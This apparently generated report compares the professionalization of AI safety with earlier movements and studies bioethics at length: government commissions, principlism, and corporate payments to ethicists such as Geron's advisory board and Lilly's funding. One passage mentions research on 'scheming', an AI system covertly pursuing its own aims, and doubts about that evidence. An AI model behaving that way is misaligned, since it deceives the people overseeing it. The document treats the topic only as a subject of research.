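# How earlier advocacy and expert movements became professions, and what that suggests for AI safety

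## What professionalization means, and why AI safety is compared with earlier movements

Professionalization turns work done by volunteers, activists or self-taught people into paid work with recognized employers, training and standards. AI safety, the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence, is partway through this change. The field began around 2000 with a few people who wrote mostly for each other, and it now includes salaried researchers, civil servants, training programmes and auditors. Bioethics, environmentalism, the atomic scientists' movement, AIDS treatment activism, computer hacking and psychoanalysis went through comparable changes earlier. Each gained money and standing, but some early members of each thought it had given up too much in return.

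Introductory accounts such as Open Oregon's *Stages of Social Movements* present paid staff as an ordinary stage in a movement's life: people become aware of a problem, organize around it, and then build an established organization that no longer needs volunteers. In *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, McCarthy and Zald (1973) argued that the activism of the 1960s reflected a change in who supplied movements' resources. In the older picture, members provide the money, labour and leaders, and their numbers show the powerful that something must change. Foundations, government and full-time employees were now taking over those functions. McCarthy and Zald found little sign that the public had become more eager to take part, as other observers believed. Voting rates in the 1960s stayed within two to four percentage points of those of the 1950s, and in a 1962 survey more than half of adults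 surveyed still belonged to no association. McCarthy and Zald admitted that much of their argument was inference. If they were right, though, leaders who no longer depend on members for money also have less reason to listen to them.

### The parts of a profession

The word covers five things that often arrive together but need not: paid posts, credentials, jurisdiction, a paying client and a code of conduct.

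A credential is a degree, certificate, membership or licence that others accept as proof of competence. People can hold one without being paid to work in the field. The AI Alignment Forum, for example, is a selective website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, it admits writers who have won "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators do not consider a paid job in the field sufficient. An unpaid writer may therefore be a member when a salaried researcher is not.

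Jurisdiction is a group's recognized right to be the authority on a kind of problem. The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), built a general theory on it, in which professions compete for problems they can claim to solve. One profession may take problems from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, or two may divide them, as lawyers and accountants did. Abstract knowledge lets a profession expand, because its members can restate an unfamiliar problem in their own terms and then claim it. Librarians have paid posts and schools of their own, yet Google has taken over much of the work of finding information, as a later review, also titled *The system of professions*, points out. The review also cautions that the theory can indicate where professions will fight, but not who will win.

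Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, studied the histories of eighteen occupations and concluded that very few occupations would reach the authority of medicine or law. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) wrote that the article's most original point concerned the kind of knowledge that supports an occupation's exclusive claim to its work. If the knowledge is too general, laypeople feel they already have it, and if it is too specific, someone can reduce it to a routine. People in AI safety have not settled what their field's knowledge covers, which will make it hard to persuade others to leave the field's problems to them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simplest definition, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and argue that it conflicts with how the field's own researchers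 and organizations talk.

Professions claim a service ideal, a duty to put the people they serve before their own gain. The paying client, who may be a patient, a company, a ministry or a foundation, can strain that ideal. Wilensky reported that bureaucracy weakens the service ideal more than it threatens experts' autonomy. If so, an expert employed by a company may keep much of their freedom over methods and still become less committed to the people the work is meant to serve. In AI safety, the client is often a philanthropic foundation or the company whose product the researcher is examining, and seldom the public that the work should protect.

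The encyclopedia entry *Profession and Professional Ethics* explains that experts could use their exclusive knowledge solely for their own benefit, so societies look for ways to control them. Codes of conduct are one way, but they have force only where an organization can discipline or expel people. AI safety had paid jobs but no such organization when Frazier (2024) described it in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. People belonged because they shared its concerns, without formally joining.

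### How AI safety began

The ideas behind AI safety are older than the field. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Such claims stayed on the margins for decades, and the astronomer Martin Rees placed some of their best-known proponents at or beyond the edge of the visionary fringe.

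In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) dates the start of formal work on AI safety to this period. Yudkowsky used decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, to study what a very capable machine would do and how its makers could give it benevolent goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He popularized the thought experiment of a machine that is given the task of making paperclips and turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. His book *Superintelligence*, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised, brought these ideas to a wide audience.

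Much of the discussion took place on web forums, especially LessWrong, a forum for "rationalists", who try to reason better by studying their own errors. Many recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that began at Oxford and looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good. Its early causes included malaria nets, and it later came to rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Its donors became AI safety's main funders, most prominently Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

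The frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, came next. In the early 2010s DeepMind offered safety researchers more resources, time and prestige than a university could, and OpenAI later did the same. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure. From about 2022, as the companies turned research into products, they tightened control over what their staff could publish.

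Burden and colleagues describe this history as speculation maturing into a rigorous academic discipline. Transformer describes a field that grew up largely outside academia and built its own substitutes for it. Both accounts can be right, because the ideas acquired formal definitions and university authors while most of the work went to companies and non-profits.

Founding culture means the beliefs, manners, social ties and ways of arguing of the people who started a movement. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI safety acculturation is neglected* gave an example. When London's main AI safety workspace rented space from WeWork, the company complained constantly about tenants who went without shoes and napped on the shared sofas. Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, existential risk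 and the very long-term future merged into a single epistemic community. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and whose knowledge governments rely on. In their account, the community's recruiting and research reinforce each other because the same forums and career advisers serve both.

### The charge of insularity, and the proposed remedy

Critics say this community funds, hires and reviews its own. Transformer reported that researchers and funders in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, homes and partners. The founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, came from the frontier laboratories, and METR hired others from organizations tied to effective altruism. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, said it was "just so much easier" to take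 someone he already knew. When David Krueger, a professor of AI, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

On this view, the harm is to the research. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, kept rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system would covertly pursue its own aims, with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago. They feared that a small, overlapping set of authors, all sincerely worried, would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They did not dismiss the risk, but they wanted stronger evidence for it.

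Frazier disputes the picture, pointing to computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and officials in several countries who hold similar concerns. He thinks this breadth protects the community from being dismissed as an exclusive set. But his examples show only that many kinds of people share the concern, while the complaint is about who gets jobs, grants and a hearing. Transformer has better evidence on that narrower point, though it comes mostly from interviews. The outlet also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so its criticism of effective altruist money goes against its own interest.

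The proposed remedy is to professionalize by adopting more of the habits of established sciences and recruiting people from outside the founding culture. Recruitment alone may not help much. An anonymous reader commenting at Transformer claimed that outsiders who finally get hired feel ostracized if they do not share the prevailing pessimism. Nobody can verify this claim, but it is consistent with the rest of this account. The post on acculturation suggests that rationalists explain customs such as the "double crux", a search for the belief on which a disagreement depends, and that the professionals hold teaching sessions of their own.

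Supporters of professionalization hope it will bring rigour, trust and reach. Reviewers who do not share a team's assumptions may catch mistakes that friends miss. The public may give the field some of the trust it has in scientists; Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults expected scientists to act in the public interest. People who have worked in ministries, courts or newsrooms can also take the argument to audiences that a web forum does not reach. These benefits are not guaranteed. Peer review in computer science is slow and unpaid, and some reviewers use ChatGPT to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, objects that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likens to three years in other fields.

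Opponents of professionalization fear timidity, capture and loss of purpose. Some evidence of timidity already exists. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read papers before release, mostly to judge how they would look, and that researchers came to avoid projects they did not expect to pass this review. This is one unnamed person's account of one company, but it describes researchers censoring themselves without being ordered to.

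Capture happens when people who should watch an industry come to serve it. Co-optation is one way this can happen. An institution takes in its critics by giving them posts, money or access, which weakens their opposition to it. Community mediation in the United States, for example, arose in the late 1970s as an alternative to slow, expensive courts, and volunteers and local control were central to it. Coy and Hedeen, in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005), trace how it became institutionalized over the next quarter century and how its relationship with the courts co-opted it to varying degrees. Selznick, in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2000), returned to the danger fifty years after his classic study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency, and warned that co-optation can compromise too many of an organization's good aims.

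One safeguard is dissent, when members openly disagree with their field's leaders, employers or prevailing views. For example, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. People can still dissent while earning a salary in the field. McCarthy and Zald observed that an affluent society lets committed radicals make a living while they pursue their cause.

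### Telling drift from a change of tactics

Loss of purpose is the hardest of these fears to test, because every organization that lasts changes. Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's actual aims away from its founding aims. A mediation centre that neighbours set up to settle their own disputes would have drifted if it came to judge itself by how many cases it cleared for the court. A new tactic or a correction based on what the organization has learned is not drift. Three questions help distinguish drift from these other changes.

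1. Did the aims change, or only the tactics? Budgets, hiring and refusals are better evidence than mission statements, which can stay the same for decades while the work moves elsewhere.
2. Did the change follow evidence or incentives? The thing to look for is what came just before it, a finding or a grant, and whether the organization would have moved had the money pointed the other way. Often both arrive together, and then the answer is a matter of degree.
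3. Would the founders have accepted the reasons? They need not have liked the result. The question is whether the argument for it would have counted as a good one by their standards, and where founders disagreed with each other it may have no single answer.

Yudkowsky's institute is a useful test case for telling correction from drift. It set out to build safe advanced AI because such a system could do enormous good, and later turned from trying to create or hasten such systems to working on their dangers. Its central activity changed, but it still hoped for a good outcome for humanity. Yudkowsky has said that he regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete, which suggests that he was persuaded by argument. Burden and colleagues could not establish when the shift occurred, so it is difficult to compare it with the institute's income at the time. As the founder, Yudkowsky seems to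 have agreed with the change, since his own thinking had moved the same way. This looks like correction rather than drift. Cases in which a new employer or client appears shortly before the change are harder to judge.

### The six earlier movements

People in AI safety have looked to history before. Luke Muehlhauser, for example, studied how young fields grow. The six movements in this report each began with a small group that had a strong culture of its own, and each shows one part of professionalization unusually clearly.

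- Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and research, won its authority quickly and from outside, and its history shows how government commissions confer jurisdiction and how companies then become clients.
- Environmentalism had volunteers and members long before it had large offices, which makes it the plainest case of paid staff taking over.
- The atomic scientists helped to create the danger they campaigned against, as some AI researchers believe they are doing, and their case shows what access to government does to campaigners.
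- AIDS treatment activists mostly lacked scientific credentials, and they show how laypeople can become experts and how a movement can split over working with the institutions it had attacked.
- Hackers taught themselves and distrusted authority, so their move into security jobs shows how employers absorb people who used to embarrass them.
- Psychoanalysts gathered around one thinker and his writings, and they show how a group can keep control of a profession by deciding who may train.

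## How government commissions changed who spoke for bioethics

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, scientists thought they would soon be able to clone people, alter human genes and produce test-tube babies. Nobody yet worked as a bioethicist, and most Americans regarded the ethical questions this raised as the business of theologians. Theologians took them up, but by the 1980s the new profession of bioethics had largely displaced them. In *The History and Future of Bioethics*, the sociologist John Evans argues that this happened because government slowly became the main consumer of ethical arguments and had little use for the kind that theologians made best.

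### Debating ends and debating means

Evans distinguishes "thick" debates, which are about ends, from "thin" debates, which are about means, a distinction he adapts from the sociologist Max Weber. In a thick debate, people ask what a technology should be for and whether that purpose is a good one. They might ask, for example, whether parents should choose their children's traits. In a thin debate, people take the purpose as settled and ask which method serves it best, such as whether a gene therapy relieves more suffering than an existing drug, at a risk worth taking.

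In the late 1970s, the theologian James Gustafson noticed that his colleagues were increasingly asking questions about means, Evans recalls in *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*. Gustafson thought asking whether to switch off a particular patient's respirator was not so different from asking whether carpenters' helpers in Kansas City should earn $8.20 or $8.55 an hour. Scientists had already framed the problem, and the ethicist only had to work out the answer.

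### How the audience changed

At first, most of the discussion of genetic engineering came from scientists. Some geneticists hoped to improve the human species, and in the mid-1960s, according to Ritola's review, also titled *Playing God?*, theologians began to ask whether anyone should want that. Both sides wrote for the public, since there were no commissions to advise. The theologians argued in openly religious language until the early 1970s, then switched to secular terms so that everyone could follow them, but they kept asking what a human being is and what medicine is for. Evans therefore doubts that they lost their place in the debate because of their religious language.

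The challenge alarmed scientists because legislators had begun to consider restricting some genetic research. According to Evans, as summarized by Wolpe (2003) in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, scientists stopped talking about improving humanity, said they only wanted to relieve suffering, lobbied against regulation, and steered the debate towards government advisory commissions. Lammers (2002), in *Squelching moral debate*, says scientists proposed advisory bodies because these could only make recommendations, whereas a regulator could forbid research.

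Congress created the first federal bioethics commission in 1974. According to *The History of Bioethics* (Stevens, 2014), the plan had shrunk considerably since 1968, when the original proposal was for a commission on health science and society. The commission Congress approved dealt only with experiments on human beings, had a four-year term and could not enforce its recommendations. Congress told its members to identify the ethical principles that should govern such experiments, but did not ask them whether the experiments served good purposes.

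Officials also needed arguments of a particular form. A national policy applies to citizens of every faith and of none, so officials cannot easily justify it by one church's view of what God intends for human beings. Members of an institutional review board, the committee that approves an institution's experiments on people, need a rule that will settle the application in front of them. Evans (2000), in *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism*, adds that people far removed from a case must be able to understand the decision and check it. The government can enforce the rules because a university that ignores them may lose its federal research funds. *Theory and Bioethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers some independent support for this account. It notes that ethicists who advise on policy, unlike those who only teach, have to find a common language and adapt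 to the agencies that sponsor them.

Lawyers, philosophers, former theologians and others who could argue in this way came to call themselves bioethicists. Theologians could still take part, but Evans thinks they had to give up the substance of their case to do so. In the early 1980s a presidential commission considered the complaint that genetic engineers were "playing God" and concluded that it was a worry about safety. Evans calls this a "transmutation" because the commission picked out a minor part of the complaint that matched an established principle and treated it as the whole. He contrasts it with a "condensed translation", which drops the religious language and much of the detail but keeps the central point. Ritola's review partly defends the commission. If playing God means any interference with nature, people do it every day, and if it means only supernatural acts, nobody can do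 it. The commissioners may have chosen safety partly because they could define it.

### From three principles to four

The 1974 commission set out its principles in the Belmont Report, which appeared in 1978. There were three, and each led to a requirement that a review board could check:

- Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain informed consent.
- Beneficence requires them to weigh the risks of a study against its benefits.
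- Justice requires them to select subjects fairly, so that the burdens of research do not fall on people who are merely easy to recruit.

The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress extended the approach to medicine as a whole in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). They used four principles: autonomy (a person's right to make their own decisions), beneficence, nonmaleficence (the duty not to cause harm) and justice. The Belmont Report had included nonmaleficence under beneficence. Critics named the method "principlism" as an insult, according to the encyclopedia entry *Principlism*, but its defenders later adopted the word.

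Board members can apply the principles without agreeing on why they are right. A Catholic, a utilitarian and a lawyer can all see that a consent form omits a serious side effect. Evans thinks this is why the method suited government so well. It also means that someone who objects to a study's aim has no obvious point at which to say so.

### Germline editing, argued both ways

Somatic gene therapy changes cells in one patient's body, and the change is meant to end with that patient. Germline editing alters an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so later generations can inherit the change.

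A theologian might begin with the limits of human authority. *The societal opportunities and challenges of genome editing* quotes two such arguments about cloning that a national commission heard in 1997. Gilbert Meilaender testified that Protestants, though they defended freedom, had never held that human dignity lies in an unlimited freedom to modify oneself. Albert Moraczewski, a Catholic priest, saw no evidence that God had given human beings the power to alter their own nature. Both arguments apply at least as well to germline editing. Counterbalance's *Are We Asking Our Scientists to Play God?* explains the phrase "playing God" as a warning against pride, in which people mistake knowledge for the wisdom to use it. All these objections would remain even if the procedure were perfectly safe.

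Someone working from the four principles would ask whether the edit prevents a serious disease, whether it might damage other genes, who can consent for people not yet born, and whether only rich families could afford it. The answers may favour going ahead. Fletcher and Anderson, quoted in *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, argued that beneficence and nonmaleficence create a duty to prevent the basic causes of human suffering, and that the search for germline therapy follows from that duty. Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu (*The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing*, 2016) also judged that editing to prevent disease is morally desirable as well as permissible.

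Principles can also justify a refusal, though often only a temporary one. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui disclosed that he had edited embryos to protect the resulting children from their father's HIV. The organizers of an international summit in Hong Kong responded that clinical trials of germline editing were too risky "at this time". Their statement, which *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reproduces, also called for a responsible pathway towards such trials. Moraczewski's objection allows no such pathway, because better technique would not change what human beings have authority to do.

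Evans (2021) recounts in *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing* that for nearly fifty years, participants in the debate agreed that a moral divide separated somatic from germline changes. Writing for OUPblog (2020), he observed that scientists were moving past that line, which he considered the last clear barrier between accepted therapy and a dystopian future. If the case for the line had come to depend mainly on safety, it was bound to weaken as the techniques improved. Cwik (2021), by contrast, finds in *Gene Editing* that the question of whether to edit genes at all has dominated the debate, although a literature on how to do it ethically has been growing. His finding counts against any claim that the question of whether to edit has disappeared, but it counts less against Evans's distinction, because the organizers in Hong Kong answered that question by discussing risk.

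### What Evans counted, and what reviewers doubted

Evans's *Playing God?* (2002) covers publications on human genetic engineering from 1958 to 1995. He divided the literature into four periods with roughly equal numbers of publications and analysed citations to see which writers treated each other as authorities and where alliances formed. He also studied documents and interviews from two commissions, one governmental and one belonging to the United Methodist Church. His early results indicated that explicitly theological ideas had moved to the margins, along with some secular forms of argument that religious advocates often used. These forms included "prophetic" arguments, which condemn the direction a society is taking, and deontological arguments, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Evans linked the change to a shift in the source of money and legitimacy from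 the voluntary sector to the state.

The loss of secular arguments supports his explanation, because secular critics of technology should have kept their place if the field had simply become less religious.

Wolpe, who worked at a university bioethics centre, admired the book but objected to Evans counting as bioethicists only the writers who argued about means. This excluded Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom almost all bioethicists regard as founders, and Leon Kass, whom President George W. Bush had appointed to lead his bioethics council. Under that definition, all bioethicists argue about means, so finding that they do is unsurprising. The decline of particular arguments across the whole literature is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on who counts as a bioethicist.

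Wolpe also doubted that commissions had invented the new style. He thought their language differed little from that of the Nuremberg Code or the Declaration of Helsinki, two earlier sets of rules for research on people. But the law professor Jay Katz, whom Stevens quotes, said the Nuremberg Code "was relegated to history almost as soon as it was born". Similar language had more effect once federal funding depended on following it.

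Ritola objected that Evans seems in several places to equate debate about ends with the view that acts are right or wrong in themselves, and debate about means with the view that only consequences count. But someone who judges acts by their consequences can still argue about which consequences are worth having. Ritola also thought Evans should have considered the general growth of applied ethics at the time, which had its own causes.

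The most important disagreement is over whether the narrowing was a loss. Wolpe thinks that people in a liberal democracy should argue about ultimate ends in newspapers, in churches and at work, and that presidential commissions do better to avoid them. Lammers objects that the commissions ended up excluding the public as well as the theologians, even though taxpayers funded much of the research. Evans later moved partly towards Wolpe's view. In 2020 he advised theologians to stay out of review boards and hospital consultation, where nobody wants to debate ends, and to try to persuade the public instead. He still thought the arrangement was incomplete, because nobody had established whether the public would choose the four principles as its aims. Counterbalance cites a Time/CNN poll in which 58 percent of respondents thought that altering human genes was against the will of God.

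### Why American doctors lost medical ethics

Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, asks why bioethics first became a profession in the United States, when new machines and research scandals troubled doctors in Europe as well. In a 2013 history that Muehlhauser (2017) quotes at length, Baker argues that American doctors had left a vacuum of moral authority. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association (AMA) treated its ethical principles as standards for each physician to interpret alone. Judges and officials who wanted an authoritative answer could not get one from organized medicine, so they turned to outsiders.

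European doctors had kept their authority, and governments dealt with them directly. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the terms of euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists played no major part. In Britain, the National Health Service quietly reserved dialysis for younger patients, and no bioethicists protested. These comparisons are the best reason to take Baker's thesis seriously, because if technology or scandal alone explained the rise of bioethics, we would expect the same profession in Europe and America.

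Stevens cites the historian David Rothman, who says leaders of American medicine "fought doggedly" to keep their authority when Congress considered a commission. This seems to conflict with the claim that doctors had abandoned ethics, since they would then have had little reason to fight. Both accounts can be true if doctors wanted to keep the right to decide but had not developed a shared position to defend. In that case, Baker explains why there was an opening for outsiders, and Evans explains which outsiders could use it.

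Medical schools quickly began to require ethics courses, according to Baker's figures. In 1972, none of the 94 schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and fifteen taught nothing on it. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics, and in 2008 all 59 schools in another survey did. Doctors had written no textbooks for the course because it had not been required, so teachers used Beauchamp and Childress's book, and new doctors learned to discuss ethics in terms of its four principles.

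Hospital ethics committees, which advise on difficult cases, spread even faster. A 1983 survey of more than 400 larger hospitals found them in only 4.3 percent. A presidential commission encouraged hospitals to set them up and published a model law for creating them, and Baker puts the share at 60 percent by 1985. Differences between the surveys may explain part of the increase, but the share clearly rose. In 1988 the organization that accredits American hospitals began to require a committee or something equivalent, and almost every hospital now has one.

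### The foundations' part

Working for government changed the arguments bioethicists made, but foundations had paid for much of the preparation. In 1969, the philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the first bioethics institute, later called the Hastings Center. Stevens reports that their first money was a loan from Callahan's mother. They refused to join a university and at first took no corporate funds. Within a year they had grants from John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation, the donor Elizabeth K. Dollard and the National Endowment for the Humanities. By 1977, the institute's annual budget was $1 million.

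The Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. A small group of its early staff wrote both the Belmont Report, which set out the government's principles, and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the medical schools' textbook.

Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million from philanthropists and other early funders, spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s, probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the philanthropists, though he admits this is hard to know. The money also came early enough that, when judges and commissioners went looking for experts, some people had already been studying these questions full-time.

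### Partisan councils and an uneven standing

The commissions worked smoothly while their members and the public accepted the principles as common ground. Evans counts eleven federal bioethics commissions between 1974 and the early 2010s, and the early ones caused little controversy. By the 1990s, embryo research had made agreement much harder. According to Commonweal's review of Evans's later book, conservatives dismissed a panel on embryo research and President Clinton's national commission, and liberals then attacked President Bush's council.

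In 2001, Bush appointed Leon Kass to chair the President's Council on Bioethics. Kass and some other members wanted to discuss what biotechnology was for. The council recommended a four-year moratorium on federal funding for research cloning. When two members who had dissented from its cloning report later lost their seats, many bioethicists saw a political purge. Scientists who could not get federal funding sought it from the states, and in 2004 Californians voted for $3 billion in research funding without a federal commission's approval.

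The dispute offers support to both sides of the argument about Evans. The council came closer than its predecessors to the debate about ends whose absence he had regretted, but the reaction to it supports Wolpe's doubt that a presidential commission is the place for such a debate. In Evans's account, the trouble arose because religious citizens who could not make themselves heard through the profession turned to activism, and party politics followed. He proposes that bioethicists learn from social scientists which values citizens hold, and apply those instead of campaigning for their own. He expects that bioethicists who took religious concerns seriously would say no to new technologies much more often. Commonweal's reviewer, who is a bioethicist, was not sure he liked a sociologist telling him when he could call himself a bioethicist.

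Bioethicists have still not settled who may use the title "bioethicist". People from many disciplines hold bioethics posts, and for decades a hospital could ask almost any of them to advise a dying patient's family. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the field's main US professional association, began certifying healthcare ethics consultants in 2018. The sociologist Charles Bosk had objected to licensing and certification years earlier. An examination can show that a consultant knows the principles, the law and the usual procedures, but how to test for better moral judgement is much less clear.

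Bioethics is now strongest as a profession in hospitals and research institutions, where accreditation and federal rules require someone to do the work. *Bioethics as Biopolitics* describes practitioners across North America who share the vocabulary of the four principles even when they disagree about what the words mean. The field has lost influence in national policy. President Obama's commission closed in 2017, and neither the first Trump administration nor the Biden administration appointed a successor. Companies have also become clients.

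### Founding culture, dissent and mission

Bioethics took its first questions from public alarm about science. Geneticists who remembered the atomic bomb told a 1963 conference that scientists had a duty to warn society about their own discoveries. Popular writers went further and attacked the power of science. Stevens finds that scientists and doctors largely stopped taking such worries to the public once there were committees to hear them. Theologians also lost standing among their colleagues. Callahan recalled that one of his hardest tasks at the Hastings Center was getting the philosophers to take the theologians seriously.

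Many people kept dissenting, some from secure positions within the field. The sociologist Renée Fox criticized principlism for years, and Bosk accused the field of treating an American regard for the individual as if it were universal. Feminist bioethicists objected that it took men as the norm. By the 1990s Callahan himself was warning colleagues not to use principles as "moral trump cards". None of them displaced principlism, which boards and hospitals had by then built into their routines. Critics outside the profession had even less access. When a presidential commission proposed in 2010 to let the synthetic biology industry regulate itself, 58 civil society organizations from 22 countries could only object in an open letter.

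Whether bioethics drifted from its mission depends on which part of the mission is meant. Patients and research subjects gained a great deal of protection. Researchers now have to ask for consent and explain the risks, and Rothman concludes that doctors can no longer decide alone whether a severely ill newborn will live. Most of the founders would surely have welcomed these changes, which addressed the scandals that had troubled them.

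The wider questions about technology fared worse, partly because of incentives. In its early years the Hastings Center argued over how activist it should be, while critics urged its staff to get out of the ivory tower and into the streets. A federal official warned in 1971 that administrators would lose interest unless the center helped to resolve problems as well as analyse them. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health refused to renew a grant for work on genetics, partly because reviewers saw a bias against technology and the center had not produced guidelines for screening agencies. Its leaders were also cautious because they wanted to avoid splitting the staff and to earn a reputation for neutrality. They settled on writing guidelines for technologies they assumed would go ahead. The center published advice on mass genetic screening but declined to join a lawsuit by Black organizations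 against compulsory sickle-cell tests for schoolchildren. In 1979 Gaylin said that he and his colleagues did not expect to resolve moral dilemmas but wanted to make sure that when an issue reached the public, "it won't be greeted with hysteria".

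## How companies came to pay bioethicists

By 2000 the Hastings Center, which at first took no corporate money, was accepting $25,000 a year from Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac. Other drug and biotechnology companies had also become donors, clients and sponsors of bioethicists. Government had wanted rules that would apply to everyone, but a company was usually concerned with one product or research programme. The ethicists it paid were often the same people whom students, reporters and review boards trusted to judge such work.

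### What each side gained

Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, became the most persistent critic of these payments. His *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001) named donors to several leading centres. SmithKline Beecham had given Stanford $1 million for a programme in genetics. Nine companies supported the University of Pennsylvania's centre, whose director, Arthur Caplan, advised doctors to refuse gifts from drug companies. The Aventis foundation gave the Midwest Bioethics Center $587,870 to study research integrity. In Hal Cohen's *Ethics on the Corporate Payroll*, the centre's president called this "the best example of altruism". Such gifts let a centre start projects that its university might not fund, and they earned the donor goodwill among people who might otherwise criticize it.

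Other money went to individuals. Evan DeRenzo, an ethicist at a Washington hospital, charged Janssen Pharmaceuticals by the hour to attend meetings, review research plans and help develop policy. Consultants were paid anywhere from $200 a day to tens of thousands of dollars per contract, according to a U.S. News article quoted by the Catholic website katolsk.no (2001). A few firms had allegedly offered stock options, which would make an ethicist richer if the company did well. Besides the income, consultants got a view of decisions that outsiders rarely see. Their clients got advice and could mention a respected name when criticized.

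Several biotechnology companies set up their own ethics boards. Some members took fees and others worked unpaid, so money cannot have been the only reason people joined.

Companies also paid for scholarship. In *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?*, Elliott (2005) cited one article, funded by Lilly, on recruiting homeless people for research, and another, funded by makers of antidepressants, on placebo trials. Besides giving the ethicist a publication, this funding got the sponsor's business discussed in a peer-reviewed journal. Lilly spent far more on a task force about rationing in critical care. In *Not-So-Public Relations*, Elliott (2003) pointed out that the company was then trying to sell Xigris, an expensive new drug for sepsis. Rampton quotes Elliott, who put the spending at $1.8 million and grudgingly admired the strategy. Ethicists could join the project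 believing they were working for social justice, and Lilly would benefit if they concluded that hospitals should not ration such drugs.

Private review boards were the most openly commercial arrangement. Companies that test drugs outside universities also need ethical approval, and for-profit boards charged about $1,200 to examine a study. Most of these boards paid their members, while university boards relied on volunteers. A company got a faster review, and if it disliked the result it could try another board. Ethicists on these boards usually had no fixed term, so a board could drop one who objected too often. Elliott conceded that there was no evidence that these boards did worse work than the volunteer ones.

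### Geron's ethics advisory board

Geron, a biotechnology company in Menlo Park, California, funded research at three American universities to isolate human embryonic stem cells, from which all the body's tissues develop. Its executives expected a public argument because researchers destroy embryos to obtain the cells. *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice* (Eaton, Farquharson and Ozawa, 2004) reports that senior managers suggested an outside board to assess the research's methods and goals. Thomas Okarma, the vice president of research and development, set up the board in 1998. That November, Geron announced that the scientists it funded had isolated the cells.

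The board's members soon joined the public debate. Two of them, the theologians Karen Lebacqz and Ted Peters, spoke at a meeting of President Clinton's national bioethics commission in January 1999. In March, five members published *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues, 1999) in the Hastings Center's journal. They agreed unanimously that scientists could conduct the research ethically, and discussed the conditions for doing so. *Monitoring Stem Cell Research*, a report from President Bush's bioethics council, noted that Geron's board had listed the moral status of the embryo as its first moral question. So the members considered more than safety and consent, and theologians, who had lost influence on government commissions, had a prominent part in the work.

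Their answer suited Geron because the company could point to a unanimous outside opinion while members of Congress, federal officials and opponents of abortion were arguing over embryo research. The five advisers gained an early say in the ethics of an important technology. One of them, Laurie Zoloth, was president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities by 2001. Elliott reports that she saw honour and status, rather than money, as the real temptations of company work.

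A unanimous opinion could come from sound reasoning or from a company choosing people likely to agree. The board's position inside Geron gives more reason for doubt, because Okarma, the executive in charge of the research, had created the board and was also assessing how well it had worked. By the spring of 1999, Geron had acquired the means to clone animals, which was likely to raise harder questions, and Okarma was considering whether to change the board's mandate and structure.

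### Lilly and the Hastings Center

In March 2000, the *Hastings Center Report*, the center's journal, published a set of articles called "Prozac, Alienation, and the Self", which Elliott had helped put together. Some contributors worried that doctors were prescribing antidepressants to people without clinical depression. The harshest was David Healy, a psychiatrist and historian at the University of Wales. In *Good Science or Good Business?*, Healy (2000) noted that estimates of depression had risen from 50 people per million in the 1950s to 100,000 per million. In Elliott's summary, Healy argued that drug companies were selling psychiatric illnesses to sell psychiatric drugs. Healy (2012) later wrote that the article had also argued that Prozac was not particularly effective and that unreported negative trials and ghostwritten papers had made it look better than it was.

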